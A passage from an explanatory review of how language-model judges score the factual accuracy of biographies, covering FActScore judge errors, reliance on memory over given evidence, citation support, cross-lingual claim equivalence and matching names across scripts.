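That balance depended on the text. Most of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, so the same judge made fewer false acceptances to offset its false rejections, and it scored PerplexityAI 9.9 points too low. Min and colleagues recommended running both judges on any new model. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 language models and a set of human-written biographies.

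In 21 of 30 wrong verdicts examined from ChatGPT with retrieval, none of the retrieved passages directly supported or contradicted the claim. Many such claims require reading a whole page. In another five, the other passages caused the error, since the judge was right when given only the relevant one. Of the remaining four, two involved claims that made no sense out of context, one had a wrong human label, and only one was a plain misreading of the right passage.

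Min and colleagues tried three search programs with Inst-LLAMA, and the results differed by less than a point. The limit of five short passages was probably a bigger problem than the choice of search program. A judge that reads the whole article avoids this limit, but the extra text could make it less accurate.

### Open-weight judges on the same biographies

The 2023 judges are hard to reproduce, since one was a commercial product and the weights of the original LLaMA are no longer easy to get. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the test so that it runs on any model from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Their prompt tells the judge to verify a sentence against a source text and to answer only "True" or "False". The program then looks for one of those words in the reply. They tried four judges on the human-labelled data, with retrieval:

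| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of the three errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

The paper's text gets the direction of some errors wrong, but the scores are clear. Gemma did about as well as ChatGPT had in 2023, when ChatGPT's three errors came to 12.7. Olmo judged far too many claims to be true, although it was one of the two best models at splitting text into claims.

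All four judges ranked the systems in the right order but understated the differences between them. The gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI was 29 points in the human judgments, 18.5 in Gemma's and fewer than 10 in Qwen's. This is expected of a judge that makes both kinds of mistake, because a bad biography contains more unsupported claims that it could accept and a good one contains more supported claims that it could reject.

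Lage and Ostermann then had Olmo split the biographies of ten models into claims and Gemma judge them. The scores correlated at over 0.99 with those from both original judges, and the ranking was the same except that one of those judges, Inst-LLAMA, had put ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4. But the scores themselves were very different, with GPT-4 getting 50.1 where the original ChatGPT judge had given it 73.1. Gemma had been much less strict on the human-labelled claims, so some of the drop probably comes from how Olmo splits the text. A correlation of 0.99 is good evidence that two judges rank models alike, but it does not show that either gives the right percentage.

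### A judge with a list of known errors

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked some 30 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the false statements from his own knowledge. He is a software researcher who isn't widely known and has no known namesakes. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, made no false statements. Others misdated his 2008 doctorate as 2007 or 2009, or gave him an award he never won.

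He then collected all the false statements into one list and gave it to five judges along with each biography, asking them to find which of the listed errors appeared in the text.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

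The published rates imply that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each found 77 of 88 errors, but Gemini 3 Pro raised one false alarm and GPT-5.2 raised 42.

An F1 of 0.93 is high, but the task is easier than FActScore's. The judge only has to recognise a known falsehood in different words, without finding evidence or deciding whether it supports a claim. As Monperrus points out, it can't detect an error that isn't on the list, so a new model that invents different falsehoods would seem more accurate than it is. The method suits repeated tests on the same few people, provided that someone who knows them keeps the list up to date.

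### Larger judges and extra roles on fixed evidence

If most of ChatGPT's mistakes in 2023 came from the passages it received, a natural test is to give every judge good evidence and see what errors remain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that professional fact-checkers have examined. The claims aren't from biographies, but the judge's task is much the same.

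Each claim came with a fixed set of passages, usually eight. Some were the answers that AVeriTeC's annotators had written from their sources, and the rest were similar passages written for other claims. The judge could answer supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence. Always giving the same answer would have been right at most 35% of the time.

| Judge | Correct, of 300 | Verdicts of supported, refuted or conflicting | Share of those that were correct |
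| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |

The smallest model scored highest, ten points above the larger model of the same family. The larger 27B model was slightly more accurate when it gave a definite verdict, but it answered "not enough information" for 151 claims, against 93 for the 9B model. One claim named two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage confirmed the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim and described the missing names as a minor gap, while the 27B model answered that the whole claim could not be verified. The prompt called for evidence of the whole claim, so the 27B model arguably followed it better, but its answer counted as a mistake because the annotators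 had labelled the claim supported.

The experiment shows that two judges can read the same evidence about equally well and still give very different totals, because they differ in how much evidence they require. It does not establish that small judges are better, since Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the 9B model, ran all the models in compressed form, and switched off step-by-step reasoning.

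They also tested a "Tribunal", in which two model roles look for quotations for and against the claim, and a program discards any quotation that isn't in the packet. An auditor then reads the remaining quotations without being told which side each was meant to support, and fixed rules turn its findings into a verdict. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal got only 164 claims right, because it reached no verdict on 132 claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise raised the judge's total from 186 to 195. Asking the 9B judge five times with the passages reordered and taking the majority verdict gave 196 for a similar amount of computation.

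Changing the models that proposed quotations had little effect, but changing the auditor had a larger one. Given proposals from the same 9B models, a 9B auditor admitted 106 findings in support of claims and a 27B auditor admitted 68. Using an auditor from a different company didn't make the errors independent. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these. A tester who adds a second judge as a safeguard should therefore measure how often the two err together, even if they come from different companies.

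### Whether judges keep to the evidence

A judge can also ignore the evidence it is given. One unsupported claim in the 2023 data was that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect, which doesn't rule out a second nationality but doesn't support one. Inst-LLAMA accepted the claim both from memory and with retrieval, while the word check rejected it. Min and colleagues attribute the error to a strong association between the name and the nationality. The judge could have guessed the nationality from the name without remembering anything about Oboh himself.

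A single case can't show how common this is, so Pavlíček and colleagues ran a broader test. They removed the annotated evidence and filled the packets entirely with passages written for other claims. Their prompt forbids filling gaps from memory, so a judge should nearly always answer "not enough information". The 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. Of these, 27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21 matched the correct label, too many for random guessing. Some of the borrowed passages may have been relevant by chance, and the judges probably remembered some of the answers, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

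A cleaner test alters the evidence so that it contradicts what the judge remembers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging Against the Reference* for judges that grade answers to questions against a reference answer. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, for example the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The judge then graded two responses, one matching the original reference and one matching the new one. It should have followed the new reference both times, even if that reference looked wrong. A judge that relied only on correct memories would score 0% after the swap, and one that rejected everything would score 50%.

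The study tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The table shows how many points of accuracy some of the judges lost when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Judge | NQ-Open (web searches) | SciQ (science) | PopQA (mostly "who" questions) | FreshQA (facts, some of which change) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
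| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8% on the science questions, no better than rejecting every response. The judges most often failed by rejecting a response that plainly matched the given reference. Their memory seems to be the cause, because a judge's accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues used its own mistaken answer as the new reference. Accuracy also fell more when they swapped in a famous name than an obscure one, and less on questions about fast-changing facts than on questions about settled ones.

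Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness is fundamental and persists in larger models, but their results for GPT-5 seem more hopeful. It lost at most 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far fewer than the ordinary version of the same size. Training a model to reason before it answers may explain the smaller losses, though GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. The problem still matters in practice because small, cheap models often serve as judges.

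Prompting a model to reason does not reliably reduce the loss. With random swaps on the science questions, it increased GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points, apparently because the reasoning reinforced the model's own belief. On PopQA, it cut the loss from 27.1 to 15.7. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss on all four sets, but the loss on the science questions was still 34.1 points.

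Some of the random swaps were absurd, such as a reference that gave a man who had never played football as the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper. A judge that rejects such a reference is breaking its instructions, but real evidence is rarely so strange. GPT-4o lost 8 to 22 points when the wrong answers were plausible. Lee and colleagues also caution that they tested only the grading of answers, not the checking of claims against passages.

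In a smaller check in *Task Matters* (2025), people reviewed 50 graded answers and also found GPT-4o leaning towards its own knowledge. The paper warns that stronger models may be worse, because conflicting text severely disrupted GPT-5.2 on tasks that called for answers from memory. But there the text overrode the model's memory, which is the opposite failure, so we can infer little from it about whether GPT-5.2 would ignore evidence as a judge.

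Whether a judge is wrong to trust its memory over the evidence depends on its exact instructions. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), a model fabricates convincing evidence against true claims and for false ones, and the prompt asks the judge to use both the information provided and its internal knowledge. Under that prompt, a judge may stick to its memory, and should when the evidence is fake. If the judge had been told to use only the evidence, the same behaviour would be a failure.

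Evidence can also disappear instead of changing. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, ask a judge for a verdict and the sentences it relied on, delete those sentences, and ask again. After several rounds, a judge that depends on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information". They measure the first reaction as

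immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion ÷ accuracy before it)

where accuracy always refers to the original label. If a judge gets 80% of claims right at first and still gives the original label for 60% after the deletion, its sensitivity is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. A judge that gave up every verdict at once would score 1.

The judges often kept their verdicts when the supporting evidence was removed. In one example, a small Llama model accepted a claim about the band Queen based on one sentence. When that sentence was removed, the model kept its verdict and cited another sentence that did not establish the claim. Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence.

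A judge that keeps its verdict after the sentence it cited is deleted may still be relying on the text, because texts often state a fact more than once and the judge may have a second sentence to cite. Deng and colleagues recognise this problem in their training data and use three other models to look for evidence that the annotators missed. A verdict that survives many rounds of deletion is stronger evidence that the judge isn't relying on the text than one that survives only the first.

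To make a judge depend more on the evidence, REAL trains it on each claim twice. The first example pairs the claim with the full text and the correct label. The second removes the supporting sentences, so the correct answer becomes "not enough information". Ordinary training includes only the first case, so it doesn't teach a model to change its answer when the evidence is removed. Judges trained with REAL depended more on the evidence than those with ordinary training.

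When a judge checking a biography relies on its memory instead of the source, the error is hard to spot because its verdict will often be right. For example, it might reject the claim about Sajid Nadiadwala's several awards from memory, even though the mistaken Wikipedia sentence it was given supports the claim. The score would then be closer to the truth but would no longer measure whether the source supports the biography.

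### Checking a cited source

Many systems now search the web and cite sources for what they write. This spares the judge a search, but a citation alone does not indicate that a sentence is accurate. In the 2023 biographies, PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so someone still has to check each sentence against its source.

The largest human–model comparison of this kind comes from TREC, a long-running series of search-system evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of NIST's human judges on answers from 45 systems, covering 36 topics. One topic, how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, is close to biography. The judge read one sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose between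 full, partial and no support. The prompt included a suggested check, which was whether "according to the citation" could accurately be put before the sentence.

On 22 topics, people labelled 6,742 pairs from scratch, and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of them. Chance agreement, calculated from the published label counts, is about 34%, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, labelling 18% of the pairs "no support", compared with 35% for people. The two sets of scores still ranked the competing systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

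On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57, but the labels weren't necessarily better. People tend to leave a suggested answer alone unless it is obviously wrong, so a test of a judge should hide its verdicts from the annotators.

A follow-up complicates the conclusion that GPT-4o was too lenient. An independent person relabelled 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge had disagreed. On those from the first 22 topics, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the NIST judge 31% of the time. The same person gave "full support" to half of all the disputed pairs, more often than GPT-4o, which had mostly chosen "partial". Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that model judges could be a reliable alternative. However, it is only one more person's opinion on the hardest cases, and it shows at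 least as clearly how much the human judges disagreed. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than the independent person did, which is consistent with the shared errors that Pavlíček and colleagues found.

GPT-4o and the human judges made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o confused related terms such as police and security specialists, overlooked details at the end of a sentence, and gave "partial support" when a passage only had the same theme as the sentence. Human judges overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One NIST judge gave "no support" to a sentence about Swift and Joe Jonas both being 19, although the passage stated this outright.

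Human judges may also have relied on memory. A NIST judge marked a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles soon after her breakup with Conor Kennedy as "full support", although the cited passage didn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in cases like this the judge already knew the story. GPT-4o read the same passage and correctly answered "no support".

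## When statements in two languages express the same fact

The best source about a person is often in a different language from the biography. If Mira Kovalenko's longest encyclopedia article were in Ukrainian, a judge checking an English biography of her would have to decide whether a Ukrainian sentence and an English claim state the same fact.

Two statements are equivalent if each follows from the other, so neither contains information the other lacks. "Kovalenko died in 1998" and the Ukrainian sentence «Коваленко померла 1998 року» are equivalent. Equivalent statements don't have to be translations of each other, since two writers can record the same death independently. A translation can also fail to be equivalent to the original if the translator drops a date or picks a vaguer word.

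"Kovalenko died in Kharkiv in 1998" is more specific than "Kovalenko died in 1998", because it implies the shorter statement but doesn't follow from it. "Kovalenko shared a prize in 1964" is only related to both, because it states a different fact about the same woman.

A judge checking whether evidence supports a claim does not need the two to be equivalent. The evidence can be more specific than the claim, but if it is less specific, the claim goes beyond it. Equivalence matters more when a program compares two articles or checks whether answers in two languages agree.

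### Names, dates, places and titles

Recognising that two statements are equivalent often takes background knowledge that neither contains. Names rarely have a single correct spelling in another script. The Russian mathematician Чебышёв appears in Latin letters as Chebyshev, Tchebychef and Tschebyscheff. Conversion can also erase the difference between names. The Chinese surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang, so two people with different names in Chinese can have the same name in English.

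A Ukrainian source might call Kovalenko "Mira Ivanivna Kovalenko". "Ivanivna" is a patronymic, meaning that her father was called Ivan. A judge can usually ignore it when deciding whether two sentences are about the same woman. But if the claim is that her father's name was Ivan, the patronymic is the evidence, so an instruction to always ignore patronymics will sometimes be wrong.

Comparing dates requires knowing which format and calendar each one uses. 03/04/1921 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Lenin was born on 10 April 1870 in the Julian calendar, which Russia used until 1918, and on 22 April in the Gregorian calendar. A judge that compares only the numbers would find a contradiction between these two correct dates. Some calendars' years also don't line up with Gregorian years. The Japanese year Taishō 10 is 1921, but the Islamic year 1340 ran from September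 1921 to August 1922. "Born in 1340" and "born in 1921" are therefore compatible, but neither implies the other.

The Azerbaijani city of Ganja was called Kirovabad from 1935 to 1989, so a birth in Kirovabad in 1950 is a birth in Ganja. Countries are harder to match. Somebody born in Kyiv in 1900 was born in the Russian Empire and in what is now Ukraine, but a judge can't infer one from the other without knowing the city.

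Degrees and offices may have no exact counterpart in another language. The Soviet "candidate of sciences" was a research degree that translators often render as a PhD, and "doctor of sciences" was a higher degree above it. A translator who writes "doctorate" for both removes the distinction. English writers often call the chairman of a Soviet republic's Council of Ministers its prime minister, which describes the job fairly well but isn't the title. Whether a judge should accept "prime minister" depends on whether the claim is about the job or the exact title.

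### Six relations between claims

The most detailed test of these relations in biographies is in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* by Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), who wanted to add facts from other editions of Wikipedia to English articles. Their dataset, CLAW-4L, contains 300 pairs of articles about women, with 100 pairing English with French, 100 with Chinese and 100 with Azerbaijani. The non-English articles yielded 89 claims on average, compared with 31 for the English ones. But the researchers favoured women whose non-English article was longer, so the dataset can't show how Wikipedia's editions compare in general.

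InfoGap, an earlier system that *WikiGap* (2025) describes, compares articles in two languages directly. It converts each fact into numbers with a multilingual model, finds the three closest facts in the other article, and then verifies the match. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) reports that InfoGap found large differences in coverage among about 2,700 biographies in English, French and Russian.

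Song and colleagues instead had GPT-5.1 extract claims from both articles and write them all in English. Every later comparison is then in one language, and people can inspect the claims before a program uses them. But the hard cases now arise during extraction. If GPT-5.1 turns "candidate of sciences" into "PhD", the next model receives two matching English claims and cannot detect the change.

The claims GPT-5.1 extracted matched human-written ones exactly with an F1 of 72 to 74 for English, French and Chinese sentences, and 67 for Azerbaijani. Different people's claims for the same sentence matched at only 74 to 86 on a similar measure, so not all of GPT-5.1's mismatches are errors.

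A second model then compares an English-side claim (A) with a claim from the other article (B) and chooses one of six labels. The examples below are about Libby Lee, who went to school in Hong Kong. The third column shows what each label would mean if A were the evidence and B the claim under test. The last two columns show how often two models chose the right label.

| Label | Example | Does A support B? | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.1 |
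| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalent | A: she attended Ying Wa Girls' School in her high school years. B: she attended it in her senior secondary school years. | yes | 94% | 97% |
| A is more specific | Only A gives the school's district. | yes | 88% | 88% |
| B is more specific | Only B gives the school's district. | in part | 91% | 93% |
| Each adds something | A gives the district and B gives the year. | in part | 85% | 85% |
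| Contradicted | B names a different school for the same years. | no | 99% | 97% |
| Not relevant | B is about another woman's death in London. | no | 98% | 100% |

The instructions tell the model that missing information is not a contradiction, and that transliterations, aliases and patronymics don't count as added detail. They also include the woman's name and both article titles, so the model doesn't have to work out who the claims are about.

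Even these examples are debatable. "Senior secondary school" can mean only the later years of what an English reader would call high school, so the first pair may not be strictly equivalent. The contradiction holds only if Lee didn't change schools. Song and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which one claim is that a woman received a master's degree from Stanford and another is that she received a PhD there. A model may call these contradictory, although she could have both degrees.

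### How the test pairs were built

The test set has 600 pairs, 100 for each label. Song and colleagues first used a similarity program to find claims from the two articles that were very close in meaning. People then confirmed 100 equivalent pairs, divided almost evenly among the three languages.

They made most of the other pairs by editing these. To make one claim more specific than the other, they deleted a detail, such as a reason, from the other claim or replaced its date or place with a vaguer one. They swapped the two claims to get pairs for the opposite label. For contradictions, they substituted an incompatible date, place or other detail. They made many of the unrelated pairs by pairing claims about different people or events. GPT-5.1 reworded the edited claims to read naturally, and people checked every pair and corrected any that didn't fit its intended label.

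GPT-5.1 averaged 93.3% over the six labels. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 92.5% by the figures in the table, although the paper's text gives 93.2%.

These scores measure only how well the models compare English statements with each other. The models never had to read French, Chinese or Azerbaijani, so 93% is not their accuracy across languages. The test is also tidier than real articles, where two sentences seldom differ in exactly one detail. Because the equivalent pairs came from the most similar claims, the test probably contains few facts that two writers expressed in very different ways. Song and colleagues also chose Qwen3.5-9B for its score on these same pairs, so that score may be slightly too high.

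The test shows that recognising equivalence is easier than recognising which claim is more specific. Gemma-3-12B correctly labelled 87% of equivalent pairs and 78% of pairs in which the more specific claim came first, but only 15% when the same claims came in the opposite order. A test of equivalence alone would not have revealed this weakness, which matters for a judge that has to notice when a claim goes beyond its evidence.

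Similarity scores can't replace the labels either. On a scale of 0 to 100, one standard program gave equivalent pairs an average of 96, contradictory pairs 88, and compatible pairs in which each claim added information 84. Contradictory claims often differ by a single word, so a similarity threshold low enough to include compatible claims would also include many contradictions.

On the real articles, Qwen3.5-9B classified 14% of the claims from the other article as already covered by the English article, 26% as adding detail to an English claim, 11% as conflicting with one, and 49% as having no counterpart. The conflict rate seems high for two encyclopedia articles about the same woman, and some of these conflicts are probably compatible facts, like the two Stanford degrees.

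### Raw text, translation or extracted claims

Song and colleagues then tested whether the extracted claims helped a model extend the English article. The model received the English article together with the other article in its original language, a machine translation of it, or only the English claims that seemed to add something. Averaged over three languages and three models, the results were:

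| What the model received | Supported additions per biography | Share of claims counted as hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original-language text | 15.9 | 29.5% |
| English translation | 19.1 | 29.6% |
| Selected English claims | 20.5 | 23.5% |

Translation and the selected claims both helped the models transfer more facts, but only the selected claims reduced hallucinations. The hallucination rates probably overstate how much the models invented, because a claim in the new biography counted as supported only if a single claim from the two source articles fully supported it. If one source claim gave a woman's school and another gave the year, a new sentence that correctly combined them could count as a hallucination. Outright contradictions made up at most 2.1% of the claims for any combination of language, model and method.

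The scoring also favours the selected claims, because GPT-5.1 wrote them and the scorer compared each new biography with GPT-5.1's claims from the same articles. A model that worked from a translation might divide the same facts differently and lose credit. Qwen3.5-9B both selected the claims and judged the results, so its mistakes could affect both steps in the same way. The 6-point advantage may be real, but a fair estimate would need people to check the finished biographies against the sources.

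A smaller test on nine long articles shows the size of this matching problem. Song and colleagues extracted English claims from each original article and from a machine translation of it, and compared them. For the translators they chose, F1 was 87 to 94 when partial matches counted, but 33 to 49 when the claims had to be equivalent. Some of the difference comes from translation errors, and some from the extractor dividing the two versions into claims differently.

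Selected claims gave the best overall balance in eight of the nine combinations of language and model. The exception was Azerbaijani with Mistral, where translation produced 23.4 supported additions and selected claims produced 17.4. Song and colleagues suggest that the extractor missed useful facts in Azerbaijani. But one translation-based biography, of the singer Aygün Kazimova, repeated the same award for country after country and reached 536 claims, only one of them supported. The study estimates supported additions by multiplying the average number of added claims by the average share of supported ones, so this biography alone could account for up to about four of the 23.4.

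### Matching people across records

A judge also has to know that the claim and the evidence are about the same person. Banks face a similar problem when they check customers against sanctions lists. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources for testing how well programs solve it. About 38% of the pairs compare two people, and most of the rest involve companies or political posts. Analysts decided whether the records matched for about two thirds of the pairs, and the other decisions followed automatically from earlier matches.

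The rule-based matcher combines 18 measures, such as how similar two names sound and whether their dates agree. The language models received an instruction to look for conflicts between the records and to answer "same" unless they found one. The instruction also told them that names vary and that a missing field is not evidence of a difference. The error rates below follow from the published results:

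| Matcher | Different entities wrongly matched | True matches missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The rules match far too readily, partly because OpenSanctions would rather have an analyst review a false match than miss a sanctioned person. In one case the list contained two men called Khalid Mehmood, both from Pakistan. Their fathers' names and identity numbers differed, but the rules gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

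GPT-4o reached an F1 of 99.0, compared with 91.3 for the rules. Answering "same" every time would have scored 87.0, because most of the pairs are true matches. Smith and colleagues found that the models' remaining errors were mainly missing matches between names in different scripts and treating small slips, such as a date off by one, as proof of a difference. An instruction to look for conflicts probably encourages the second error, and it would work poorly for dates from two calendars.

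GPT-4o's F1 of 99 doesn't rule out a serious problem with matching names across scripts, because only 3.8% of the pairs compare a Latin-script name with one in another script. Its missed matches amount to about 0.7% of all pairs. If all of them were cross-script, it would have missed nearly a fifth of the cross-script pairs. The data may also leave out the hardest cases, because analysts saw only pairs of records in which a search program had already found some similarity.

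Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of script in *Same Entity, Different Script*. They took 601 people with two known names, such as a usual name and a pseudonym, and asked models, in Marathi, whether both names belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recognised 35.1% of the true matches when both names were in Latin letters and 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It almost never matched two different people. Gemma-2-2b had the opposite bias. In Devanagari, it accepted 92% of the true matches and about three quarters of the false ones.

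Automatically converting the Devanagari names into Latin letters did not reliably help Qwen. The five conversion schemes produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of the names, whereas supplying that spelling brought Qwen's results back to the Latin level. Much of the problem was also that Qwen answered "no" to nearly all the pairs, even though it could often tell true matches from false ones. When Gopal and colleagues added a fixed amount to its score for "yes", its average accuracy on true and false matches in Devanagari rose from 52.5% to 87.9%.

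### Prompts that tolerate different names

A tester can try to prevent missed matches by telling the judge which differences to ignore. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for short answers in ten languages in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a list of correct names and a model's answer, and decided whether the answer referred to the same entity as any name on the list. They prompted it to allow for "script variations, honorifics, transliterations, or common synonyms" in each language, and to return only true or false for each item.

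This judge accepted more answers than exact string matching did, by an average of 3.5 percentage points in English and 8.1 in Icelandic. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to spelling variants and inflected forms that string matching rejects. That explanation is plausible, but accepting wrong names would also widen the gap, so we can't tell from the gap alone how many of the extra acceptances were right.

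Other prompts allow different kinds of variation. The judge in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) accepts both "Chhatrapati Shivaji Maharaj" and "Shivaji Raje Bhosle" as the founder of the Maratha Empire, but marks an answer wrong if it isn't in the language of the question. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the judge ignores the response's language if the central fact is right. It receives a reference answer in that language, another in English, and a list of English aliases. A list of aliases is probably safer than a general instruction to be tolerant, because a person can check the list beforehand.

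At the other extreme, *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether two English sentences have the same meaning. Names, dates and titles must match exactly, and any additional fact makes the answer "no". A judge following this prompt would reject "Kovalenko died in Kharkiv in 1998" as a match for "Kovalenko died in 1998". That is correct when testing for equivalence, but too strict when the longer sentence is evidence for the shorter one.

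A judge that tolerates differences between names may merge two people. If it treats "Shivaji" as close enough to the founder's full name, it could also mistake his grandson, who ruled as Shivaji II, for the founder. Biographies that combine namesakes, like the one of the two Dick Hanleys, already get too much credit, and this tolerance would make the problem worse.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, tested this with people from the Mongol world, whose names survive in many scripts and spellings. The test included five pairs of different people with identical names. Two people in the records are both called Oghul Qaimish, for example, and only their dates, relatives and political circumstances distinguish them. Five models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, got none of the 25 answers right from the names alone. Declining to decide would have been reasonable with so little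 information, but it did not count as correct. When the models also received a description of each person from the sources, they got 24 right and declined to decide on the last one.

Names sometimes made the answers worse. Chen and Zhang also gave the models the descriptions without the names, and the small model Qwen3-8B correctly separated ten pairs of people that it merged when the names were included. A biography judge could reduce this risk by using dates, relatives and posts held to decide whether the claim and the evidence are about the same person before comparing the facts. It would also need the option to answer that the evidence is not enough to tell who is meant.

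## How judge accuracy varies with language

Suppose a subject model has written a biography of Mira Kovalenko in Ukrainian. A tester can translate it into English and have the judge check its claims against an English article. The tester can also leave it in Ukrainian and give the judge either a Ukrainian article or the English one as evidence.

| Set-up | Main advantage | Where errors enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
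| Translate the biography and check it against English evidence | The judge works in English, with the same evidence for every language. | The translator may change or drop a fact. English sources may lack facts that local ones record. |
| Judge the biography in its own language against local evidence | Nothing needs translating. | Local articles are often short. The splitter and the judge may handle the language less well. |
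| Give the judge a claim and evidence in different languages | The tester can use the best source in any language. | The judge has to match names, dates and titles across languages while deciding on support. |

Even if the biography correctly states that Kovalenko headed a laboratory, the claim could still fail. The translator might write "department", the article might omit the laboratory, or the judge might misread a Ukrainian sentence. Any of these would count in the score as the subject model's mistake.

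### Two studies from 2024

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies of national leaders in nine languages, then used GPT-3.5 to translate the non-English ones into English. A small model, Mistral 7B, split the biographies into claims and judged each claim against English Wikipedia, with the word check from FActScore.

The test of the translation step used human-labelled English biographies from 2023, whose correct scores were already known. GPT-4 translated them into the other eight languages, and the translations then went through the whole process. The average score stayed within 4 points of the human one in every language. Across individual biographies, the correlation with human scores was 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 for the English originals. Google Translate did worse than GPT-4, with an average error of 3.8 points instead of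 0.4, and it sometimes changed a person's gender partway through a text.

This is a fairly easy test of translation because the texts were originally in English. A biography first written in Korean or Bengali would contain more names and titles with no settled English form. The average error was small, but the error for a single biography typically varied by 13 or 14 points. The small average also depended on the word check, without which Mistral's scores were about 17 points too high.

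In the main experiment, GPT-4's biographies scored 63% in Spanish, 62% in both English and Swahili, 58% in Bengali, and 49% in both Korean and Chinese. The Bengali biographies scored close to the English ones, but they were shorter and contained fewer facts.

*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) directly compared English evidence with local evidence. Six open-weight models wrote biographies of 485 people who have Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages of the study. Mistral 7B was again the judge, and GPT-4 was the translator. The table gives average scores, which include a penalty for biographies with fewer than ten claims. "High-resource" languages are those with a lot of text on the web.

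| Language of the biography | English prompt, English evidence | Local prompt, English evidence | Local prompt, local evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Japanese | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource, such as Korean and Hindi | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

The last two columns use the same prompt and evidence for English, so their English scores should be nearly identical. They differ by 1.5 points, so small gaps elsewhere mean little. The drops from switching to local evidence are too large to dismiss, however. Accuracy fell by 11 points in the high-resource languages and 13.5 in the medium-resource ones.

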